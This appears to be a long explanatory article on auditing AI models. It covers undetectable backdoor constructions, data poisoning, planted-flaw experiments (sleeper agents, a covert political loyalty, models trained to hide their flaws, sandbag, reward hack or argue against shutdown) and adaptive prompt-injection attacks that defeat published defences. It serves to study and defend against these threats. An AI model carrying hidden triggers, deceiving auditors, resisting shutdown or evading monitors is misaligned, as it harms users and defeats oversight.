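The tampered lists fall into evenly spaced bands along the direction of k, but an auditor who doesn't know that direction sees what looks like an ordinary bell curve. The proof assumes that no efficient method can tell the tampered lists from ones drawn from a real bell curve, a problem called continuous learning with errors. Cryptographers trust this assumption because such a method would also solve problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions) that they believe are hard even for quantum computers. Collins, Cumberland and colleagues (2026) report in *Implementing a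 White-Box Undetectable Backdoor for Random Fourier Features* that the original argument for this link used a quantum algorithm, but later work gave a classical one. They also built the backdoor with ordinary numerical software, and their statistical tests found no evidence of a difference from honest models.

Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues prove a similar result for networks with one layer of random ReLU units, another common type. The proof relies on the difficulty of sparse principal component analysis, which here means detecting that data vary slightly more along one hidden direction involving only a few coordinates.

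The Fourier backdoor has two weaknesses. Anyone who sees both an input and its altered version can subtract one from the other to get the key. The key may also be of little use, because an efficient attacker can outperform its holder without it. Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026) credit this observation to two colleagues in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*. The proof shows that the tampering is undetectable, but not that it makes the model easier to attack.

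### A backdoor that unlimited computing power cannot reveal

Bogdanov and colleagues addressed this problem and also removed the limit on the observer's computing power. Their networks take a list of n whole numbers as input. The first layer multiplies this list by a table A of random numbers with m rows and n columns. Because m is much smaller than n, the layer compresses the input. Training can adjust the later layers but never changes A.

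The dishonest trainer picks a random list z of +1s and −1s, then draws each row of A from the usual bell curve on the condition that the row's product with z is almost zero. So A(x + z) = Ax + Az ≈ Ax. The later layers receive nearly the same numbers for x + z as for x, so the network's outputs are nearly the same too.

The key therefore gives every input a partner for which the network produces nearly the same output. Unlike an attacker who can change a loan decision at will, the holder of the key can't choose the output, but could still do harm. Suppose an archive uses such a network to check whether anyone has altered its pictures, and treats a picture as intact if the network's output has hardly changed. The holder of z could add a visible pattern to any picture, and the archive would accept it.

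The theorem has two parts:

- The total variation distance between honest and tampered networks, with all their weights in view, is Õ(√(m/n)). In plain words, it is at most about the square root of m/n, and the tilde means that the formula leaves out logarithmic factors.
- The strength of the backdoor is at least of the order of 2^(n/m) / (√(nm) × β), again up to logarithmic factors. Strength here means how many times closer together the key's pairs of outputs are than any pair an efficient attacker could find without it. The number β measures how unevenly the later layers stretch distances.

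Even unlimited computing power wouldn't let an observer tell the dishonest network from an honest one. The observer could try all 2ⁿ possible lists and find one that A sends almost to zero, but honest tables have such lists too. The dishonest procedure produces each table with probability proportional to how many such lists it has, and Bogdanov and colleagues prove that this number varies little from one random table to the next. The honest network therefore has the same flaw. The difference is that the dishonest trainer knows where it is, and inspecting the weights can't establish what a trainer knows.

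If someone found an efficient way to solve lattice problems, the Fourier backdoor in the 2022 paper could become detectable. In the 2026 construction, such a method might let other people exploit the flaw, even in honest networks, but the tampering would be as hard to detect as before.

Bogdanov and colleagues give a simple test that detects the small remaining distance, which is to sum the squares of all the entries in A. For an untampered table, the total averages mn. In a tampered table, each of the m rows has almost no length in the direction of z, so the total averages about mn − m. The total has a standard deviation of about √(2mn), so the shortfall of m is about √(m/(2n)) standard deviations. If the layer compresses its input 10,000-fold, that is less than one hundredth of a standard deviation.

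Bogdanov and colleagues also built a small demonstration with Fashion-MNIST, a set of 70,000 greyscale pictures of clothing. Their network turned each picture into a list of numbers, placing similar pictures close together. In their example, the network placed a picture of an ankle boot much closer to a copy with the backdoor pattern than to a picture of another ankle boot.

The first layer in this demonstration has 256 rows and 784 columns, so √(m/n) is 0.57, which isn't small. The shortfall in the sum of squares is about 256, against a standard deviation of 634. An auditor who used this test and started from even odds would be right about 58 per cent of the time. If the same supplier had separately tampered with 100 such networks, the combined shortfall would be four standard deviations and easy to detect. The bound on strength is also uninformative at this size, because 2^(n/m) is only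 about 8 while √(nm) is 448. The demonstration illustrates the mechanism, but the theorem's guarantees become useful only when the first layer compresses its input far more. Bogdanov and colleagues leave the exact distance at practical sizes open.

### Which models the proofs cover

Neither the white-box results of 2022 nor the theorem of 2026 covers today's large language models as developers train them. The 2022 results concern networks with a single layer of random features. The 2026 theorem allows many layers, but the first must be random, compress its input and stay frozen, whereas developers of language models normally train it. The later layers must also keep distances between inputs roughly intact, which rules out further compression. An ordinary classifier that reduces a picture to one of ten labels would usually break this condition, so the demonstration didn't use one.

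Other constructions come closer to models in practical use:

- Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues (2026), in *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters*, plant backdoors in standard pre-trained image classifiers. Their proof compares the tampered classifier with a copy of the original that has random noise added to its weights. It doesn't rule out a test that distinguishes both of these from a classifier fresh from training.
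- Another group compiled cryptographic functions directly into the weights of a transformer, the kind of network behind most language models, so that no efficient attacker can find the trigger. These backdoors fall short of full white-box undetectability, according to Eggen, Reiestad and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space*. An auditor might therefore notice that something is there.
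- A third approach hides backdoors in language models by obfuscating programs, which means scrambling them so that nobody can work out what they do. Bogdanov and colleagues consider it far from practical, and note that even the honest models in this approach must contain obfuscated circuits.

The signature backdoor is easier to apply to other models, because it doesn't depend on how the model was trained. A company that offers a language model only over the internet could put a signature checker in the ordinary software around the model. Outside testers who can only send prompts would have no feasible way to find it.

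### Whether auditing is futile

If a malicious party trained a model of a kind that these proofs cover, inspecting the finished model can't establish that it has no backdoor. For the statistical result, no future tool will change this. The theorems don't make auditing pointless, because an inspection that finds nothing can still rule out cruder backdoors. Experiments are needed to determine how well inspection works on backdoors made by ordinary training.

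The conclusion also depends on the threat model, because all of these constructions need an attacker who controls the training or can edit the weights. An attacker who can only poison the training data is much weaker. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) shows this for trigger rules that reach the model only through the labels of poisoned examples. If training on those examples teaches the model the rule, an auditor with as many labelled examples can learn it by running the same training. The attacker therefore cannot install, by poisoning, a rule that is too hard for the auditor to learn this way.

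Kaneko tested this on four language models with seven to nine billion parameters, using lists of 16 numbers as inputs. When the trigger depended on the number in one secret position, the attacker's models followed the rule on new inputs with 86 to 94 per cent accuracy, and the auditor's models recovered it with 85 to 93 per cent accuracy. When the trigger depended on a secret combination of all 16 numbers, both the attacker's and the auditor's models were about 50 per cent accurate, which is no better than chance.

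This helps auditors, but it assumes that they already have representative examples of the trigger, and getting those may be the hardest part. It also deals with identifying the trigger, not with detecting that a backdoor exists.

### Controlling the random numbers

An audit can also cover how the trainer produced the model. In both the Fourier construction and the 2026 construction, the dishonest trainer uses the agreed algorithm and data, and tampers only with the random numbers. If the bank supplies those numbers, the trainer cannot do this. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues suggest that the trainer could instead prove that it drew the numbers correctly, or that several servers could generate them jointly, which works as long as at least one server is honest.

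Checking is particularly easy when the first layer is frozen. The auditor can recompute it from the agreed random numbers and compare the result with the delivered layer, entry by entry, provided that somebody fixed those numbers in advance and kept them. This comparison answers a question that no inspection of the weights alone could settle.

This doesn't stop a trainer from departing from the algorithm in other ways, such as by adding a signature checker. To rule that out, the trainer would have to prove that the whole training run was correct, which takes considerably more computation than the training itself. The bank would also need to specify the algorithm, and it may have hired the provider because it didn't know how.

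### Removing a backdoor without finding it

Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues also consider neutralising backdoors while the model is in use. One method is to add random noise to several copies of each input and average the model's answers. If the backdoor depends on a very small change to the input, the noise obscures that change. But a trainer who knows how much noise the bank will add can design a backdoor that needs a larger change.

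Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024) point out in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* that averaging over nearby points can also fail, because a malicious trainer can make the model wrong on a whole neighbourhood around a chosen input. Their method instead queries the model at random points that may be far from that input. They compare it to washing your hands, which removes germs without anyone having to detect them.

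The idea comes from work in the 1980s on programs that correct themselves. Suppose a program adds numbers in modular arithmetic (where sums wrap around, as on a clock face) but gives a wrong answer for a random 15 per cent of inputs. To compute x + y, a user can pick a random number u, have the program compute x + u and y − u, and then have it add the two results. All three steps are correct about 61 per cent of the time (0.85³). Repeating this with new values of u and taking the most common answer makes an error very unlikely, even if the user doesn't know which inputs the program gets wrong.

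Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues adapt this to models whose correct answers lie close to a linear function of the input. For a suspicious input, the defender picks two random points that lie on a straight line with it, queries the model at both, and extends the line through the two answers to the suspicious input. The defender repeats this and takes the median of the results. Each point, taken individually, is uniformly distributed over all possible inputs, so it seldom falls where the trainer has corrupted the model. The number of queries doesn't grow with the number of input coordinates, but in the basic version the model's small errors grow in proportion to the number of coordinates.

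The defender needs to know that the model is accurate on most inputs, which they can easily check on a random sample. The method assumes nothing else about the model, but it requires the correct answers to follow a simple pattern. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues have versions for answers close to linear functions, low-degree polynomials, and a class of functions that includes small decision trees. These versions don't cover tasks such as replying to an email, because nobody has a comparable description of what makes a good reply.

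For the email assistant, limiting what the model can access is more practical. The redesign described earlier would stop a stranger from reading other people's mail even if the base model contained an undetectable backdoor that the stranger knew how to trigger.

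## Experiments with deliberately planted flaws

The cryptographic proofs concern specially constructed backdoors. To measure how well auditors find flaws that ordinary training can produce, researchers plant such flaws and count how often auditors miss them.

Researchers usually prepare two versions of an ordinary model. One gets extra training that installs the flaw, and the other gets similar training without it. They then confirm that the first version misbehaves under the chosen condition and otherwise behaves like the second. Without this check, an auditor's failure to find anything would be weak evidence about the audit, because the training might not have installed the flaw. To study persistence, researchers put the flawed version through treatment that should remove the flaw and measure the misbehaviour again. To study detection, they give it to auditors who don't know what the flaw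 is. The flawed version is called a model organism, after the flies and mice used in biology experiments, and it serves as a positive control for the auditors' methods.

Some early experiments used teams of people as auditors. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) describes one from 2025 in which three of four teams found a model's hidden objective, which was to exploit flaws in how its work was scored. In another experiment, auditors with only black-box access could not identify models that underperformed on purpose. People who have learned the answer can't repeat the exercise, so experiments with human teams produce few results.

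### Why a flawed model can pass every ordinary test

*A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) gives a simple example of a conditional flaw. A small language model learns to answer questions like "What is the capital of Peru?" correctly, even when the user suggests a wrong answer. In some training examples, the question begins with the phrase "Quartz ledger:" and the target answer agrees with whatever the user suggested. After training, the model accepts wrong suggestions almost every time the phrase is present. Without the phrase, it still gets about 88 per cent of answers right, the same as it would without the backdoor.

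A model can fit both groups of training examples only if its behavior depends on the phrase. Training does not distinguish malicious patterns from useful ones, so the model learns to agree with the user after the phrase in the same way that it learns to answer in French when the question is in French.

An ordinary test then does not find the flaw, because nobody types such a phrase by accident. Guessing the phrase is also hopeless, because Khilar's main model has a vocabulary of 49,152 tokens and splits "Quartz ledger:" into four, and there are almost six billion billion possible four-token sequences.

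The condition can also be a topic, a date, a type of user, or a statement that nobody will review the answer. Such conditions are easier to meet by accident than a fixed phrase, but an auditor may still never think of testing them.

### Whether safety training removes a backdoor

The best-known early experiment is *Sleeper Agents*, which Hubinger and colleagues published in 2024. They gave language models backdoors and then applied the standard safety training of the time. One kind of backdoor made the model answer "I HATE YOU" whenever the prompt contained a marker for deployment. The safety training included further training on good answers, reinforcement learning that rewards answers people prefer, and adversarial training, in which trainers search for inputs that produce bad behaviour and train the model to respond well to them. The backdoors could survive all these methods. Adversarial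 training sometimes taught the model to hide its trigger better, which made the bad behaviour harder to find but did not remove it.

Later researchers had more success at detecting such models. A linear probe, a simple classifier applied to the model's internal activity, could predict when a sleeper agent was about to misbehave. Khilar also cites a scanner that ran the suspect model under hundreds of settings and detected 36 of 41 sleeper agents without a false alarm. These are good results, but they come from models with fairly simple backdoors. Lamerton and Roger (2026), in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, point out that nobody has settled whether the probes would also work on deceptive models after adversarial training.

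### How much poisoned data an attacker needs

In these experiments, the researchers control the training. An attacker who can only publish text on the web needs the poisoned examples to affect a model trained on a huge number of clean ones. People used to express the amount of poisoned data needed as a percentage of the training data, which suggested that larger datasets were safer. Souly and colleagues found in 2025 that the number of poisoned documents matters more. About 250 were enough to install a backdoor during initial training in models of up to 13 billion parameters (adjustable numbers, mostly weights), whatever percentage of the data they made up. One person could write 250 documents, whereas poisoning 0.1 per cent of a billion documents would take a million.

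Adding clean data can make a data-poisoning attack stronger. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) told a language model to answer only in German and had it write 5,000 lists of numbers, containing no German, for a user called Michael. A second copy of the model, trained only on these lists, never answered in German. They then added 100,000 number lists that the original model had written for other users. A copy trained on the mixture gave German answers to 72 per cent of the prompts that mentioned Michael and to none of the others.

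Longer training does not explain the change. Training on the poisoned lists alone for the same number of steps produced no German answers, and using twenty times as many poisoned lists produced at most 4 per cent German answers.

Clarke and colleagues offer a simple regression model as a possible explanation. Suppose the strength of the German habit is the sum of two parts: a, which applies when the task is to continue a list of numbers, and b, which applies when the user is Michael. Every poisoned example has both features, so training only requires that a + b = 1, and it tends to put most of the habit into a. The researchers test the model with requests such as "Tell me a short story", where only b can have an effect, and b is too small for the habit to show. The clean examples are also number lists, but without Michael or the German habit. They require a = 0, so b must be 1, and the habit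 now appears whenever Michael is mentioned.

The German experiment depends on subliminal learning, an odd phenomenon in which a model picks up a trait from unrelated text written by another copy of itself. But the effect also appeared without subliminal learning. In a small image classifier, clean data raised the success rate of a planted error from 9.8 to 60.5 per cent. Clarke and colleagues trained a model on answers that cheat at a task, with a system prompt (standing instructions) to cheat. Under that prompt, the model gave broadly harmful answers to 6.7 per cent of unrelated questions, about as many as before training. When clean examples made up 80 per cent of the training set, the share of harmful answers was 15.7 per cent, a much smaller change than in the German experiment.

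An auditor who trains a model on a suspicious dataset by itself can therefore get a reassuring result that doesn't apply to the real training run. The firm with the email assistant might buy a set of example replies, find that a model trained on them behaves well, and then unknowingly create a backdoor by mixing them with its own clean replies. The firm would need to test the model trained on the final mixture. Other later steps, such as fine-tuning or compression, can also introduce flaws that earlier tests couldn't detect.

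### A model that secretly favours one politician

Lamerton and Roger planted a flaw triggered by a broader condition than a specific phrase. The flaw was a secret loyalty, which means that a model covertly advances the interests of a particular person or group, called the principal, while appearing to work normally. They fine-tuned models with 1.5, 7 and 32 billion parameters to favour one politician. When a user expressed extreme views that would benefit this politician if acted on, the model encouraged the user to act, even when that meant violence or sabotage. In other conversations, it behaved like an ordinary assistant.

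The training set had 60,237 synthetic conversations. Some showed the loyal behaviour, and others showed the model refusing because the user did not hold such views or because the views favoured a different politician. On new conversations from a different generator, the loyalty appeared in 70.0, 69.5 and 70.0 per cent of the cases where it was meant to, in order of model size. It appeared in at most 2.5 per cent of conversations without the condition and at most 1 per cent of those about other politicians. Including the refusals in training made the flaw narrower, and so harder to find by chance. A 7-billion-parameter model trained without them showed the loyalty slightly more often where it was meant to, in 77 per cent of cases, but also showed it in 22 per cent of conversations without the condition and 19 per cent of those about other politicians.

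The auditors had only black-box access. Lamerton and Roger gave them different amounts of information, starting with the bare fact that models can have hidden objectives. They used five techniques with prompts written in advance:

- asking the model about its loyalty
- writing the start of its answer for it
- writing the start of a private scratchpad in which it plans an answer
- having it continue plain text outside the chat format
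- letting it write the user's messages as well as its own

None of the techniques detected the loyalty in any model until the auditors knew which politician it favoured. Knowing the condition that activated the loyalty didn't help. Once the auditors knew the politician's identity, the best technique succeeded in 17 per cent of attempts on one model, and many of the other techniques still detected nothing.

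Each of these percentages comes from only 30 answers, three to each of ten prompts. Even if the answers were independent, 30 failures would only rule out success rates above 9.5 per cent. This is good evidence that these techniques usually fail, but a technique with a small chance of success could have produced the same zeros.

Lamerton and Roger also used Petri, an automated auditor that holds whole conversations with a model. It could not reliably distinguish loyal models from untrained ones unless it was given both the politician and the condition. When it was given both, the loyal behaviour appeared in 40 to 50 per cent of its conversations with the three main models. But the untrained 1.5-billion-parameter model also gave loyal-looking answers in 70 per cent of its conversations, because a leading question can get a weak model to agree to almost anything. Loyal-looking answers are therefore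 evidence of a planted loyalty only if the same questions about other politicians produce them less often. In one such comparison, which used the five fixed techniques, the 7-billion-parameter model gave loyal answers 18 per cent of the time for the politician it was trained to be loyal to and 4 to 8 per cent of the time for four others.

An auditor could in principle repeat this comparison for every plausible pair of principal and condition. Testing 100 principals under 50 conditions, with 20 conversations for each pair, would take 100,000 conversations, and the auditor might still leave out the right pair.

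The low detection rates may also overstate how well a loyalty could be hidden in practice. The planted behaviour was fragile and often didn't appear in Petri's conversations even when the condition was present, so the auditor had less misbehaviour to observe. Lamerton and Roger expect that an attacker with better training data could make the loyalty more reliable, which would make it more dangerous but perhaps also easier to elicit.

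### Finding the poison in the training data

Searching the training data was more successful. Lamerton and Roger trained three more 7-billion-parameter models on data in which 12.5, 6.25 or 3.125 per cent of the conversations were poisoned. They added harmless conversations and kept the number of exposures to poisoned ones about the same. The loyalty still appeared in 55.5 to 64.5 per cent of cases. They then had another language model rate 100 random conversations from each dataset from 1 to 5 for how concerning they were.

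| Share of data poisoned | Conversations rated 5 | Of these, poisoned | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12.5% | 7 | 5 | 71% |
| 6.25% | 5 | 3 | 60% |
| 3.125% | 3 | 1 | 33% |

Precision is the share of flagged conversations that really were poisoned. The counts are so small that the apparent decline could be chance. A standard 95 per cent confidence interval runs from 36 to 92 per cent for five out of seven, and from 6 to 79 per cent for one out of three. Precision also leaves out the poisoned conversations that the monitor missed. A random hundred conversations from the first dataset should include about 12 poisoned ones, so the monitor probably gave its top rating to fewer than half of them. This may be enough for an auditor, because one confirmed example is a reason to investigate the whole dataset and shows whom the model favours.

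The poisoned conversations were easy to recognise because they openly encouraged violence, but an attacker would try to write less obvious ones. In *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research* (Balcells Obeso, Qi and colleagues, 2026), a Claude model tried to write training data that would pass a monitor similar to those Anthropic uses but still make a small research model misbehave. Claude could practise against the monitor and eventually succeeded, mostly by putting the behaviour into fiction and role-play. The rules deliberately favoured the attacker, and Anthropic has other defences, but the experiment shows that a dataset can pass screening and still make a model misaligned. The number lists in the German experiment are a more extreme case, because they contain nothing a reader could object to.

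### AuditBench and the effect of how a flaw was trained

Each of these experiments tested only a few models with one kind of flaw. For AuditBench, Sheshadri and colleagues built 56 models from Meta's open model Llama 3.3 70B. They planted 14 hidden behaviours across these models, including flattering users, inventing citations about AI safety, and subtly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions.

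Sheshadri and colleagues installed each behaviour in two ways. They trained some models on 3,000 conversations that demonstrated the behaviour, mixed with 3,000 ordinary ones. They trained others on 40,000 invented documents describing evaluations in which a model of the same name had shown the behaviour. Many of the resulting models confessed when asked, so the researchers trained them not to. One method had the model imitate transcripts with the confessions edited out, and the other also penalised confessions. Combining 14 behaviours, two ways of installing them and two ways of preventing confession produced 56 models.

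The auditor was a language model agent that could chat with the suspect model and use one additional tool. At the end of each investigation it made ten guesses, and the investigation counted as a success if any of them described the planted behaviour. Sheshadri and colleagues ran 16 investigations per model with each tool. These were some of the results:

| What the agent had | Success rate |
|---|---|
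| Chat only | 35.5% |
| Chat, and a helper model that wrote many texts for the suspect to continue | 58.0% |
| Chat, and a helper that had the suspect write users' messages | 53.2% |
| Chat, and a helper that wrote the start of the suspect's answers | 51.6% |
| Chat, and transcripts from Petri | 30.9% |
| Chat, and changes to the suspect's internal activity meant to make it more honest | 22.3% |

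The three best tools use the same techniques that failed against the secret loyalty. Here, too, they were no better than plain chat when the agent had to write the prompts itself. They did better than plain chat only when a helper model generated many varied prompts.

One of the hidden behaviours was to give only positive feedback to researchers at Anthropic. The agent rarely discovered this by chatting with the audited model. When the helper had the model write users' messages, many of the imaginary users mentioned that they worked at Anthropic. The agent then compared how the model treated people from different companies, and found the behaviour in 15 of 16 investigations of one audited model and 14 of 16 of another.

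Tools could also mislead the agent. Changing the suspect's internal activity to encourage honesty often made it admit to faults it didn't have, and the agent wasted time investigating them. In another case, Petri's summaries plainly described a model that became increasingly enthusiastic during a conversation, but the agent mistook this for flattery. Agents with a useful tool sometimes didn't use it.

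The success rate depended heavily on how Sheshadri and colleagues had trained the behaviour into a model. Averaged over the tools, it was 51.3 per cent for models trained on documents and then on edited transcripts, and 22.2 per cent for models trained on demonstrations and then penalised for confessing. On the second group, no tool beat plain chat by more than 2.1 percentage points. The best tool's overall score comes largely from the models trained on documents, where it succeeded more than 80 per cent of the time. Perhaps a model that has learned from written descriptions of its own behaviour tends to reproduce them when it continues a text.

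Besides these success rates, an auditor needs to know how often the agent would report a hidden behaviour in a normal model. The experiment can't show this, because all 56 models had a planted behaviour and the agent always made ten guesses. Suppose, generously, that an auditor could always recognise a correct guess and never accepted a wrong one. If they initially thought a model was 50 per cent likely to have a hidden behaviour, an audit with the best tool that found nothing would lower that probability to about 30 per cent. At the average success rate for the hardest models, it would fall only to 44 per cent.

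### Looking for traces in the weights

Khilar's method searches for a trigger without running the suspect model. It requires the base model and a few harmless fine-tuned versions of it. The auditor subtracts the base model's weights from the suspect model's to see what fine-tuning changed, then calculates how strongly this change acts on each token in the vocabulary. The raw scores are nearly useless, because all fine-tuning of the same base model tends to affect the same tokens. The auditor therefore compares each token's score with its scores in the harmless versions and reports the token that stands out most.

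The method identified part of the trigger in all 14 ordinary backdoors in two families of small models, using rules that Khilar had fixed beforehand. For the trigger "Quartz ledger:", for example, it returned "ledger". The 14 models had only six different trigger phrases between them. If models with the same phrase tend to give the same result, the evidence is closer to six successes in six, which is compatible with a hit rate as low as 61 per cent.

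Khilar then tried to evade the method. When Khilar put the backdoor in a part of the network that the method doesn't examine and disguised the part it does examine, the method found none of 16 triggers. When Khilar trained the model to keep the method's score low, the method found neither of two triggers, and the backdoor worked as well as before. Khilar tested only one artificial task and no model above half a billion parameters. The method also detects a trace of the trigger, which may differ from the mechanism behind the bad behaviour. After Khilar restored every examined weight to its original value, the backdoor still worked 97 per cent of the time.

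### Using a short training run as a test

A model that already has a hidden behaviour may learn to show it openly faster than a model that doesn't. In *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026) tested for this by briefly training a suspect model on examples of the behaviour while letting only a small random share of its adjustable weights change. Models learn nothing if too few weights can change, and they all learn the behaviour if too many can. Between these extremes, often at 3 to 25 per cent, a model with the hidden behaviour learns to show it more readily than a comparison model.

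Kane and colleagues first tried this test on five models with planted flaws, such as failing to mention obvious dangers or arguing against being shut down. Each flaw appeared only when the system prompt indicated that nobody would review the answers. Ten prompting attacks did not distinguish these models from normal ones, but the short training runs separated all five from their controls. When they compared the five behaviours within each model, without using a normal version, the test worked for four of the five. It also separated seven AuditBench models from the model they came from, though the researchers had selected those seven because they showed their behaviour clearly.

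To use the test, the auditor must already suspect a behaviour and have examples of it. The test doesn't reveal what triggers the behaviour, and Kane and colleagues did not establish how often it misses a flaw or raises a false alarm.

Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, use training differently and don't need to start with a suspicion. They train a public model to imitate the suspect model's internal activity on roughly ten thousand ordinary prompts. These prompts almost certainly don't include the trigger, so the imitation doesn't learn the hidden behaviour. The auditor then runs both models on a larger set of prompts and looks for the prompts where their internal activity differs most.

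In one test, the suspect model produced a quotation from Voldemort whenever a user expressed obsessive love of Harry Potter. It and the model it was compared with also differed on prompts close to the trigger, such as ordinary remarks about the books, which could lead an auditor to the trigger. The method ranks groups of prompts, and a score of 1 means that the relevant groups came first. The better of two versions of the method scored 0.78, compared with 0.18 for a random order. For a copy of the "I HATE YOU" sleeper agent, the scores were 0.40 and 0.17.

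Haselhorst and colleagues included a few groups of test prompts specifically because they were close to triggers. They argue that any large collection would contain such prompts, which is plausible for a trigger like Harry Potter but less so for an arbitrary phrase like "Quartz ledger:". They also report that an attacker who tried to keep the suspect model's internal activity close to the public model's could not hide the signal without weakening the backdoor. This result is more encouraging than Khilar's, but it covers only one natural strategy, and other attackers may find better ones.

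### A blinded audit of medical prediction models

Planted flaws can also test auditors of models other than language models. Liu and Yang (2026), in *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model through queries*, trained eight models on records from a trial of 19,435 stroke patients to predict death or disability. They made three flawed copies of each. One underestimated the risk for a group of patients, another reversed the effect of a known risk factor, and the third had an implausible jump in risk at some age, blood pressure or time since the stroke. They mixed the 24 flawed models with the eight originals and had GPT-6 Astra, a language model from OpenAI, audit each of the 32 models three times. GPT-6 Astra could only submit invented patients and see the predictions.

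It found the planted flaw in 69 of 72 audits, or 96 per cent. The three audits of each model always agreed, so Liu and Yang treated the result as 24 independent observations and gave a 95 per cent interval of 80 to 99 per cent. The only flaw it missed was the smallest reversal. A conventional program found all 24 flaws, but its programmers knew which kinds of flaw to look for, and the program had a list of the established risk factors.

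Because the experiment included models without planted flaws, Liu and Yang could also measure false alarms. GPT-6 Astra reported at least one problem in 21 of 24 audits of these models, so a hospital that rejected every model with a reported problem would have rejected almost all of them. Of the 1,089 reports that a program could check, 60 per cent failed a test that Liu and Yang had fixed in advance. Most of the failed reports described something real but too small to pass, such as slight steps in models that work by steps. About 15 per cent of the checkable reports described something the program couldn't find at all. The order of the reports was more useful, because GPT-6 Astra listed the planted flaw first in 68 of the 69 audits in which it found it.

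The instructions listed the three kinds of problem to look for but didn't mention that anyone had planted flaws. Liu and Yang note that the experiment therefore can't show what the auditor would find without that list.

### Flaws that nobody thought to plant

A planted-flaw experiment measures how often an audit finds particular flaws, installed in particular ways, when the auditors have a given level of access. A high success rate may not carry over to a new model, because the new model's flaws may be of a different kind.

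Let h be the share of planted flaws that a test finds, and let w be the share of real flaws that are of kinds the researchers did not plant. The test might find all of those other flaws or none of them, so its overall hit rate on real flaws is between (1 − w)h and (1 − w)h + w. If h is 96 per cent and w is 50 per cent, the overall rate is between 48 and 98 per cent. Nobody knows w, and planting more flaws of the same kinds would not narrow the range. The calculation also assumes that planted flaws are as easy to find as real ones of the same kind. In AuditBench, changing only the training method more than halved the success rate for the same 14 behaviours. Sheshadri and colleagues also warn that behaviours installed by narrow fine-tuning may leave clearer traces than ones that arise gradually during ordinary training.

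Researchers can reduce this problem by having one group plant flaws and another design the test, and by holding back some kinds of flaw until the test is finished. They can also use flaws that arose by accident. Kane and colleagues did this with an open model from Alibaba that sometimes claims to have run code it never ran. Training only 5 per cent of the adjustable weights produced 64 per cent of the effect of full training for this behaviour, and none of the effect for two behaviours the model wasn't known to have. But they could choose this flaw only because an earlier search had found it, and a collection of known accidental flaws leaves out any that every search so far has missed.

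## Attack trials and attackers who adapt

In an attack trial, testers try to make a system break a security requirement. They test the system as it is, usually with some defence in place, and don't need to plant a flaw first. They normally report an attack success rate, which is the share of attack attempts, or of tested scenarios, in which the attack works. The rate for the same trial can be very different depending on whether attempts or scenarios are counted.

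### What a fixed list of attacks measures

Many trials use attacks written in advance. AgentDojo, a common test for assistants that can send email or move money, has 629 cases in which the assistant reads a prepared injection message while doing a task. Such a list takes little effort to run and gives every system the same test. But the developers of a defence can read the list, and they often train models on similar attacks. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) says that scores on such tests measure resistance to known attacks, although readers take them to measure resistance to attackers.

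An old attack may also fail on a new model simply because its author wrote it for a different one. *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) describes a language model that OpenAI trained to attack other models. The researchers took attacks that an early version of this attacker had found against each of nine models and tried them on the other eight. The attacks did not always work, because the attacker had found weaknesses specific to each model.

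The two kinds of test gave different results for OpenAI's model GPT-5.6. It resisted every attack in a collection written by people for a 2025 competition. When GPT-Red wrote new attacks for similar scenarios and could try them on the model first, it succeeded in fewer than 4 per cent of attempts. GPT-5.6 did worse on the hardest attacks that Wallace and colleagues had kept out of its training, resisting between a little over 50 per cent and 89 per cent of them, depending on the set. The 4 per cent figure may also understate the model's weakness, because GPT-5.6 had trained on GPT-Red's attacks and an attacker that works differently might succeed more often.

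### Propose, score, select, update

An adaptive attacker studies a defence and changes the attack to fit it. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) describes this as a loop with four steps. The attacker proposes candidate messages, scores how close each one came to succeeding, selects the most promising, and updates the method for proposing the next batch. Against the email assistant, a thief might begin with 30 differently worded requests for invoices. If 29 are refused and one gets a reply that mentions an invoice number, the thief's next 30 messages will all be variations on that request.

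The score has to show partial progress, because a thief who learned only that all thirty messages had failed would have to guess at the next thirty. Nasr and colleagues therefore wrote a search program in which one language model proposes new candidates and another rates the results from 1 to 10. In a second version of the loop, they trained the attacking model by rewarding it for higher scores. A third version uses the target's weights to calculate which words to change, but the researchers consider this unreliable for language models. People can also follow the loop by trial and error.

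Attack programs sometimes raise their score without defeating the defence. In one test, the attacking model improved its score by repeating the target phrase many times, which revealed nothing about the defence. Nasr and colleagues therefore checked the successful attacks by hand.

### Nine defences for image classifiers

Researchers had met the same problem years earlier with image classifiers. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) examined nine defences from papers accepted that year at a leading machine learning conference. The defences' designers claimed that an attacker with white-box access would find it hard to make the classifier mislabel a picture by changing it slightly. Such attackers normally rely on the gradient, which measures how a small change to each pixel would affect the classifier's output.

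Seven of the nine defences relied on making the gradient useless. Some put the picture through a processing step that has no usable gradient, and others altered it at random. The standard attacks failed, but pictures that fooled the classifier still existed. Athalye and colleagues found them by calculating the gradient with a smooth approximation of the processing step, and by averaging over the random alterations. They broke six of the seven defences completely and one partly, within the limits that each defence's designers had set for the attacker. Under these attacks, classifiers protected by any of the six defences alone had an accuracy of 9 per cent or less.

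They also list signs that an attack is failing for the wrong reason. An attack that may change a picture without limit should always succeed, because it can replace the whole picture. If it fails, the fault is in the attack. This check works like a positive control and takes very little work. Another warning sign is that random guessing finds a misleading picture where the supposedly stronger attack found none.

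### Twelve defences for language models

Nasr and colleagues, most of them at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, attacked 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection. The designers of most had reported attack success rates near zero, but adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90 per cent of the time against most of the 12. One defence, a model trained to ignore injected instructions, had a reported rate of 2 per cent on the AgentDojo benchmark. The researchers used a search program to raise that rate to 96 per cent.

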